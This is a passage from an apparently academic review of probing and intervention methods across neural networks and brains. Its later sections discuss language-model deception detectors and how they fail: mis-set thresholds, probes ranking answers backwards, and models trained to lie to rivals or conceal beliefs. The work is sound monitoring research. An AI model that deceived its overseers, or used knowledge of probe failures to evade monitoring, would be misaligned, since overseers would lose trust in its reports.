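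Steering can fail even when a probe works very well. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied π₀.₅, a network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe with weights w recovered how much of the task remained, explaining 95% of the variation. To change the probe's reading by an amount δ, they added

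(δ / ‖w‖²) w

to the hidden state, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. They used this to move the robot's apparent progress forward by a fifth of the task. Probes on later layers detected no change, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from later in the task.

The signal may have been specific to the picture, because the probe's reading stayed almost the same when the instruction changed, for instance from a pear to an apple. The steering test was also demanding, because a robot that really was further along would see its arm and the objects in different places, and steering did not supply that information. Steering's failure shows that this direction doesn't control progress by itself, but the network may still use progress in combination with what it sees.

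### Concepts that a model can put into words

A probe starts from labels that an experimenter supplies. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, starts from what hidden states do to the output. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the hidden state would alter the final hidden state at the same token and every later one. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. If W holds the readout's weights, each row of

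WJ

is a direction associated with one token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider", for example, is the one that on average makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later.

Only around 25 of these directions are strongly active at any one time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the hidden states that can be built from a small number of these directions. The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's hidden states.

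The main intervention swaps two concepts by exchanging how much of each concept's direction the hidden state contains. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the new concept's answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

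Part of the study's evidence follows from how the researchers found the directions. They selected each one for its effect on a word, so swapping "soccer" for "rugby" predictably changes which sport the model names. This doesn't explain the spider result, because the direction for "ant" promotes the word "ant" and not the number 6. The "ant" direction might have contained a little of "6" by accident, but this is unlikely because swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer.

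Gurnee and colleagues also found the intermediate concepts without using J. They averaged the hidden states for prompts that implied a concept, such as China, and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split the result into a part inside the J-space, which held 10 to 15% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the concept's J-space values at their original levels, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials. Most of the signal that a probe could pick up therefore had little effect on the answer except through the J-space. Semedo and colleagues found a similar division, in that V2 followed only a small subset of V1's patterns, but they could not edit those patterns to test their effects.

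De-Wit and colleagues would also want to know what receives the signal. If many later computations receive it, one swap should change all their answers to match. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in a model's hidden states during prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for concepts that were already strongly active.

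The researchers also identified some of the attention heads that relay J-space directions. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. When the researchers placed a concept in the J-space and asked the model what it detected, its answer named the concept in 54% of trials. Switching off the 1% of middle-layer heads that best relayed J-space directions reduced this rate to 9%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

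Whether the model uses a signal can also depend on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states at the tokens of the question that followed. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But the swap did not stop it from continuing the passage in Spanish or detecting a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" was active in the J-space in all these tasks.

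This supports Harding's decision to define use relative to a task, even though that makes the definition less general. The model may still use such a signal somewhere when it continues the passage, because it could draw on the passage's own tokens, which the swap left unchanged.

Ablating the J-space more broadly gave the same division between tasks. When the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each token across many layers, excluding those for words the model was about to output, accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed.

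Some J-space signals therefore meet the receiver test for some tasks, because later layers respond to them in a way that depends on what the signals stand for. This conclusion doesn't require the comparison in the paper's title, which refers to a theory of human consciousness. It also doesn't cover everything the model represents, because the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many swaps failed.

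### Effects through dormant pathways

A successful patch shows that a change to the hidden state *can* alter the output. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that it may do so through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose a hidden state has three entries, (s, 0, s), where s is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The readout computes

margin = 2h₂ + h₃

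where h₂ and h₃ are the second and third entries. The first entry varies with number, but the readout ignores it. The second has a large weight, but it is always zero. Only the third entry does any work.

Now patch from a plural sentence into a singular one along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. This adds (1, 1, 0) to the singular state:

(−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1)

The margin becomes 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for a plural sentence. A probe along this direction also decodes number perfectly, so the direction passes both tests. But the third entry, which normally determines the answer, still has its singular value. The patch used the variation in the first entry to activate the second. Copying the first two entries in full would not have changed the margin, because the second is zero in both runs.

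Ablation is no safer. Removing the diagonal direction from either state brings the margin to 0, so the model appears to depend on it.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied that by this definition even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions, and that the cases Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how they trained and evaluated their patches. The reply has some force, because networks often spread a property over many entries, and an entry that looks dormant on one set of inputs may be active on another. But the arithmetic shows that a patch can succeed without using the network's normal route. Researchers can look for this by checking whether the patched state resembles any that arise naturally. Here the patched state, (0, 1, −1), resembles neither of the natural states, (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1).

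The method behind the J-space is less prone to this error when it is used to read a signal. In the example, it would give the direction (0, 2, 1), which puts no weight on the entry that the readout ignores. The reading would come entirely from the third entry, the one that matters. But a swap along that direction would still act mostly through the second entry.

Steering can also control a feature through a dictionary entry that never becomes active for that feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions, on a tiny network whose features he knew in advance. Such networks sometimes save space by storing two features in opposite directions. The usual measure of a match ignores sign, so an entry that points along one of these features matches both. But the entry becomes active only for the feature it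 points towards. When the opposite feature is present, ablating the entry has no effect, while steering backwards along it controls that feature precisely. Steering alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the entry tracks the opposite feature.

### When any algorithm fits

The most ambitious interventions test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. Researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate variables and look for an *alignment map*, a rule that translates hidden states into values of those variables. They then patch the hidden states to change a variable's value and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same change. If it always does, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

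Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them can be as complicated as one likes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the proof as showing that existing methods of this kind can produce explanations even for random networks.

For example, suppose a network correctly reports whether two lights are both on, and its hidden state is different for each of the four combinations. Two algorithms could describe the network. One records each light separately. The other records whether at least one light is on and whether the lights differ, and answers "yes" if at least one is on and they match. For either one, an unrestricted map can be a lookup table that lists which hidden state to substitute for each change to a variable.

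In a run with only the first light on, the researcher can set "second light" to "on". The first algorithm then predicts "yes", and the table substitutes the hidden state for two lit lights. If she instead sets "mismatch" to "no", the second algorithm also predicts "yes", and another table substitutes the same hidden state. The network answers "yes" both times, so both algorithms pass, although they describe different computations. This happens because the tables contain the steps that the researcher meant to find in the network.

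Most researchers who use alignment maps restrict them to linear ones, for much the same reason that neuroscientists restrict decoders to weighted sums. This excludes lookup tables, but it assumes that the network stores the variables linearly. The Othello probes show that whether it does can depend on how the experimenter describes the variables. Testing a map on inputs not used to construct it, and searching for equally good maps in randomised networks, would give some protection against lookup tables without that assumption.

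Huang and Chang copied a token's whole hidden state from one run to another. This method needs no map, so the result cannot be an artifact of the researcher's tool. But a hidden state carries many properties and the patch transfers all of them, so it can show that later layers depend on that token without showing which property affects them.

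## Uses in which the experimenter is the intended receiver

Researchers sometimes only want to learn something from a signal themselves, so they don't need to know what later layers or brain areas do with it. De-Wit and colleagues make an exception for such uses, which include lie detection, tests of awareness in coma patients, and reconstructing what someone is watching. A correlate can be enough for these purposes, just as a barometer is enough for forecasting rain even though turning its needle by hand would not bring rain.

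De-Wit and colleagues add, without explaining why, that the usefulness of these methods is not totally separate from whether the brain uses the signal. The two are almost separate for reconstruction, because anyone can compare the reconstructed film with the real one. Whether the brain uses the signal matters more when the observer wants to conclude something that she cannot check.

### Prosthetic control

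In 2012, Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported that a woman paralysed by a stroke had drunk coffee from a bottle using a robotic arm, which she controlled through electrodes in her motor cortex. For this to work, the recorded activity only has to predict the movement she wants. The decoder doesn't have to combine the neurons' signals in the way her spinal cord would.

The computer can even give a signal a use it did not have before. In 1969, Eberhard Fetz rewarded monkeys with food when a single neuron in their motor cortex fired faster, and the monkeys learned to raise its firing rate. A user of a robotic arm can adapt in a similar way. She also sees at once when the arm moves incorrectly, so engineers can retrain the decoder if the correlation weakens.

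### Awareness in unresponsive patients

A test of awareness is harder to check. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a woman diagnosed as vegetative, meaning awake at times but unaware. They asked her to imagine playing tennis when she heard "tennis" and walking around her house when she heard "house". According to *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness*, her brain activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy people doing the same tasks.

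Critics objected that the two words might have triggered the activity automatically. In *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007), Owen's group answered that additional data ruled this out. *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* still considers an automatic response possible and argues that the scan did not show a conscious decision to cooperate.

This dispute is about what caused the activity, not about what the rest of the patient's brain did with it. When a patient squeezes a doctor's hand on command, the squeeze is evidence of awareness because the patient would normally have to understand the command and choose to obey it. For the scan to be evidence of awareness, the activity it records must also normally require understanding and choice. Prediction alone cannot establish this, since nobody has an independent record of which unresponsive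 patients are aware. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* therefore separates patients who follow commands covertly from those whose brains process language without evidence of conscious processing.

Answers to questions are better evidence than responses to single words. *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*, a review, describes a study in which five of 54 patients could change their brain activity at will, and one of them used the two kinds of imagery to answer questions. A question such as whether someone has a brother has different answers for different people, so the words alone cannot trigger the correct answer. Five yes-or-no answers in a row would all be correct by chance only once in 32 attempts.

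*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set of figures, from 353 adults at six centres. Of the 241 who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded to them on fMRI or EEG. False positives are unlikely to explain this, because even a 10% false-positive rate per patient would produce only about 24.

*Can she hear me?* applies the figure of up to one in four to patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, the newer name for the vegetative state. But Bodien and colleagues' 241 patients included many who already showed some awareness, such as by following objects with their eyes. The study's percentages work out to about 20% for patients in a coma or vegetative state.

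A negative result means much less. Of the 112 patients who did respond at the bedside, only 43 (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG, perhaps because the tasks require minutes of sustained attention. Suppose that a doctor thinks there is an even chance that a patient can follow commands, and that the test detects 38% of those who can and never gives a false positive. A negative result then lowers the probability only to

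0.62 / (0.62 + 1) ≈ 38%

The proportion of unresponsive patients who passed the test ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, and fMRI and EEG results matched barely more often than expected by chance. Bodien and colleagues attribute some of the variation to differences in methods and patients. One centre's figures are therefore a poor guide to how well the test works at another.

### Lie detection with fMRI

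Andrew Kozel and colleagues reported in 2005 that they could detect lies about a mock theft. Each participant took either a ring or a watch and then denied having taken either. The researchers tested their method on 31 people whose scans they had not used to develop it, and correctly identified the stolen object for 28 of them (90%). But everyone lied about one of the two objects, so the study did not test whether the method could recognize someone who was truthful about both.

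In 2009, Kozel's group tried the approach on people, some of whom had taken part in a mock act of sabotage. It flagged all nine participants who had taken part, but also 10 of the 15 who had not. Based on these small numbers, a positive result multiplies the odds of guilt by 1 / (10/15) = 1.5, which raises a 50% chance of guilt to 60%.

A court would need the method to detect lies by defendants, who have far more at stake than volunteers following instructions. In the laboratory, lying goes together with extra effort and with remembering the stolen object. An honest defendant may also make an effort and remember the object, so activity that reflects either could count against her. Testing the method on real defendants would address this most directly, but researchers seldom know for certain which defendants lied. They would have to argue that the activity comes from lying itself, which is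 more than the exemption for correlates was meant to require.

### When a reliable cue stops working

A decoder can pass every test in one setting and fail in another. For example, suppose a classifier has to separate lies from honest answers, which are equally common, using two cues. Cue A matches the correct label in 95% of training cases but only 50% of cases in a new setting. Cue B matches it in 80% of cases in both settings, and the two cues' errors are independent.

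During training, cue A changes the odds of a lie by a factor of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and cue B by a factor of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The classifier therefore follows A whenever the cues disagree:

| Classifier | Accuracy in the training setting | Accuracy in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on both cues | 95% | 50% |
| Restricted to cue B | 80% | 80% |

Testing on held-out cases from the training setting would not reveal the problem, because cue A still predicts the label there. Only when the setting changes does the information cue A carries about the label fall from 0.71 bits to zero. Adding labelled cases from the new setting to the training data helps. Once they make up more than a third of the data, cue A matches fewer than 80% of the labels overall, and the classifier uses cue B instead. The classifier's accuracy in the original setting then falls from 95% to 80%.

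A correlate is useful to an experimenter as long as the conditions that made it correlate persist. When those conditions change, it matters whether the system itself uses the signal. A signal that helps produce lies should be present wherever lies are produced in the same way, while a by-product of lying may disappear. But even a signal that the system uses may be absent under the new conditions, because the system might produce lies differently there.

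### Probes for truth and deception

Some researchers want to monitor language models with probes that read truthfulness or deception from hidden states. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of a model instructed to be either honest or deceptive. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports their AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive case higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

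A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. The original study reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set this threshold from the scores of individual tokens rather than each reply's average score. After they corrected this, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction did not change the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

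Even the corrected probe could help choose which replies a person should read. But if one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 7% of the replies it flagged would be deceptive.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubt that such probes find what a model believes. They trained probes on a language model's hidden states for true and false statements about topics such as animals and cities, then tested them on a topic left out of training. A probe of the last layer classified 82.6% of scientific facts correctly. Its accuracy was 40.8% on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 17%, so negation seems to have changed this probe's output, but not often enough. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on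 the negated facts only to 52.6%.

The probes seem to have learned some property that coincided with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". Training on more varied examples can rule out some of these properties. But researchers can train only on statements they already know to be true or false, so a probe might learn "true and easy to verify". It would then fail on the hard questions for which people most want a lie detector.

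Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their probe looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as the probabilities of truth should. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that many other properties meet this condition. For any statement x and property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x or not P) = 1

so a probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" would be just as consistent. In their own tests of the method, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the probes had usually learned which sentences contained a negation.

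Even an accurate probe might not reveal a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare using such a probe to taking stock market advice from an uncle who is always wrong. His niece can make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but he doesn't believe her forecasts or use them when he buys shares. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* therefore includes use by the model among its conditions for a belief, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. The truthfulness probe for Gemma partly met this condition of use, since ablating its direction changed some of the model's answers.

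### A truth probe that ranked answers backwards

Jayabahu's September 2026 study shows how a truth probe can fail in a new context while the truth remains easy to decode. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it must report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every rival falsely.

A probe trained to decode the secret bit on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The labels suggest why:

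| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical on ally trials, so the probe could have learned either the bit or the required answer from the training data. The columns are opposites on rival trials, so a probe's AUROC for the bit and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1. Here they are 0.006 and 0.994. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model no longer held the truth, although another probe could decode it without error.

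Identical labels don't always lead to this failure. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on their ally trials still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. The labels don't determine which property a probe will learn, and accuracy on ally trials doesn't show which one it has learned.

An experimenter choosing between retraining a probe and keeping an old one faces the same difficulty. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions without changing its weights. For one wording, a probe retrained on the new ally trials and a probe kept from another wording were both perfect on those trials, but on rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the kept probe scored 0.986. But keeping the old probe is not always better. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, probes from the simpler game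 scored as low as 0.282.

The probes trained on both kinds of trial had two advantages, less ambiguous labels and about twice as many examples. Training them also required labelled cases of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving. Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probes may simply have read a copy of it.

Inferring from the score of 1.000 that the model represents the truth would be another case of the decoder's dictum. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma model along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. This result gives little evidence that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't count against using the probe as a monitor in this game.

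### Whether tested reliability is enough

Someone who only wants a warning can reasonably argue that a monitor needs good test results, not a theory of belief. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors. The aim is to prevent harm, whatever the model believes, so a probe that responds to misbehaviour in general rather than lying in particular could still help an auditor who has other tools. Their "strong hope" is that a detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence.

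Their own results are more encouraging for the weak hope. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest replies. When researchers prompted models to lie, the kind of probe proposed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median score of 0.85. On models trained to conceal a behaviour or a belief, it scored 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A new probe, which reads the hidden state as the model answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.81 on the prompted models and 0.65 on the trained ones.

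The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. In one test, the models acted on a belief about the user's gender but denied having it. The older probe performed at chance even when a prompt produced this behaviour, so it apparently didn't generalise to that kind of lie. The newer probe scored 0.85 with the prompt but did worse after training, which suggests that the training caused its failure. An experimenter could not have predicted either failure from a single accuracy figure on ordinary prompted lies.

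*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a more demanding design, in which researchers train a probe on one type of lie and also test it on others. For two of its four models, however, the only other types come from tests that pressure the model to avoid giving harmful information. Cooney and colleagues checked one such dataset for a different model and disagreed with 34% of the labels that marked a response as a lie. If all of those labels were wrong, a perfect detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

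Labelling statements as lies is a problem even when the dataset is clean. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues looked for such beliefs in their models' written reasoning. But verifying a hidden belief is a form of lie detection, so such a test can include only lies that some method can already detect.

If a probe catches all of 300 randomly chosen lies, a tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of lies from the same source. That is a good reason to rely on the probe for similar lies, even if nobody knows whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The result doesn't justify the same confidence for a model trained in a different way, or for lies on subjects where nobody knows the truth. Evidence that the model uses the information could make success in those cases more plausible, but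 it would come from an intervention in one setting, which researchers would have to repeat in the new one.
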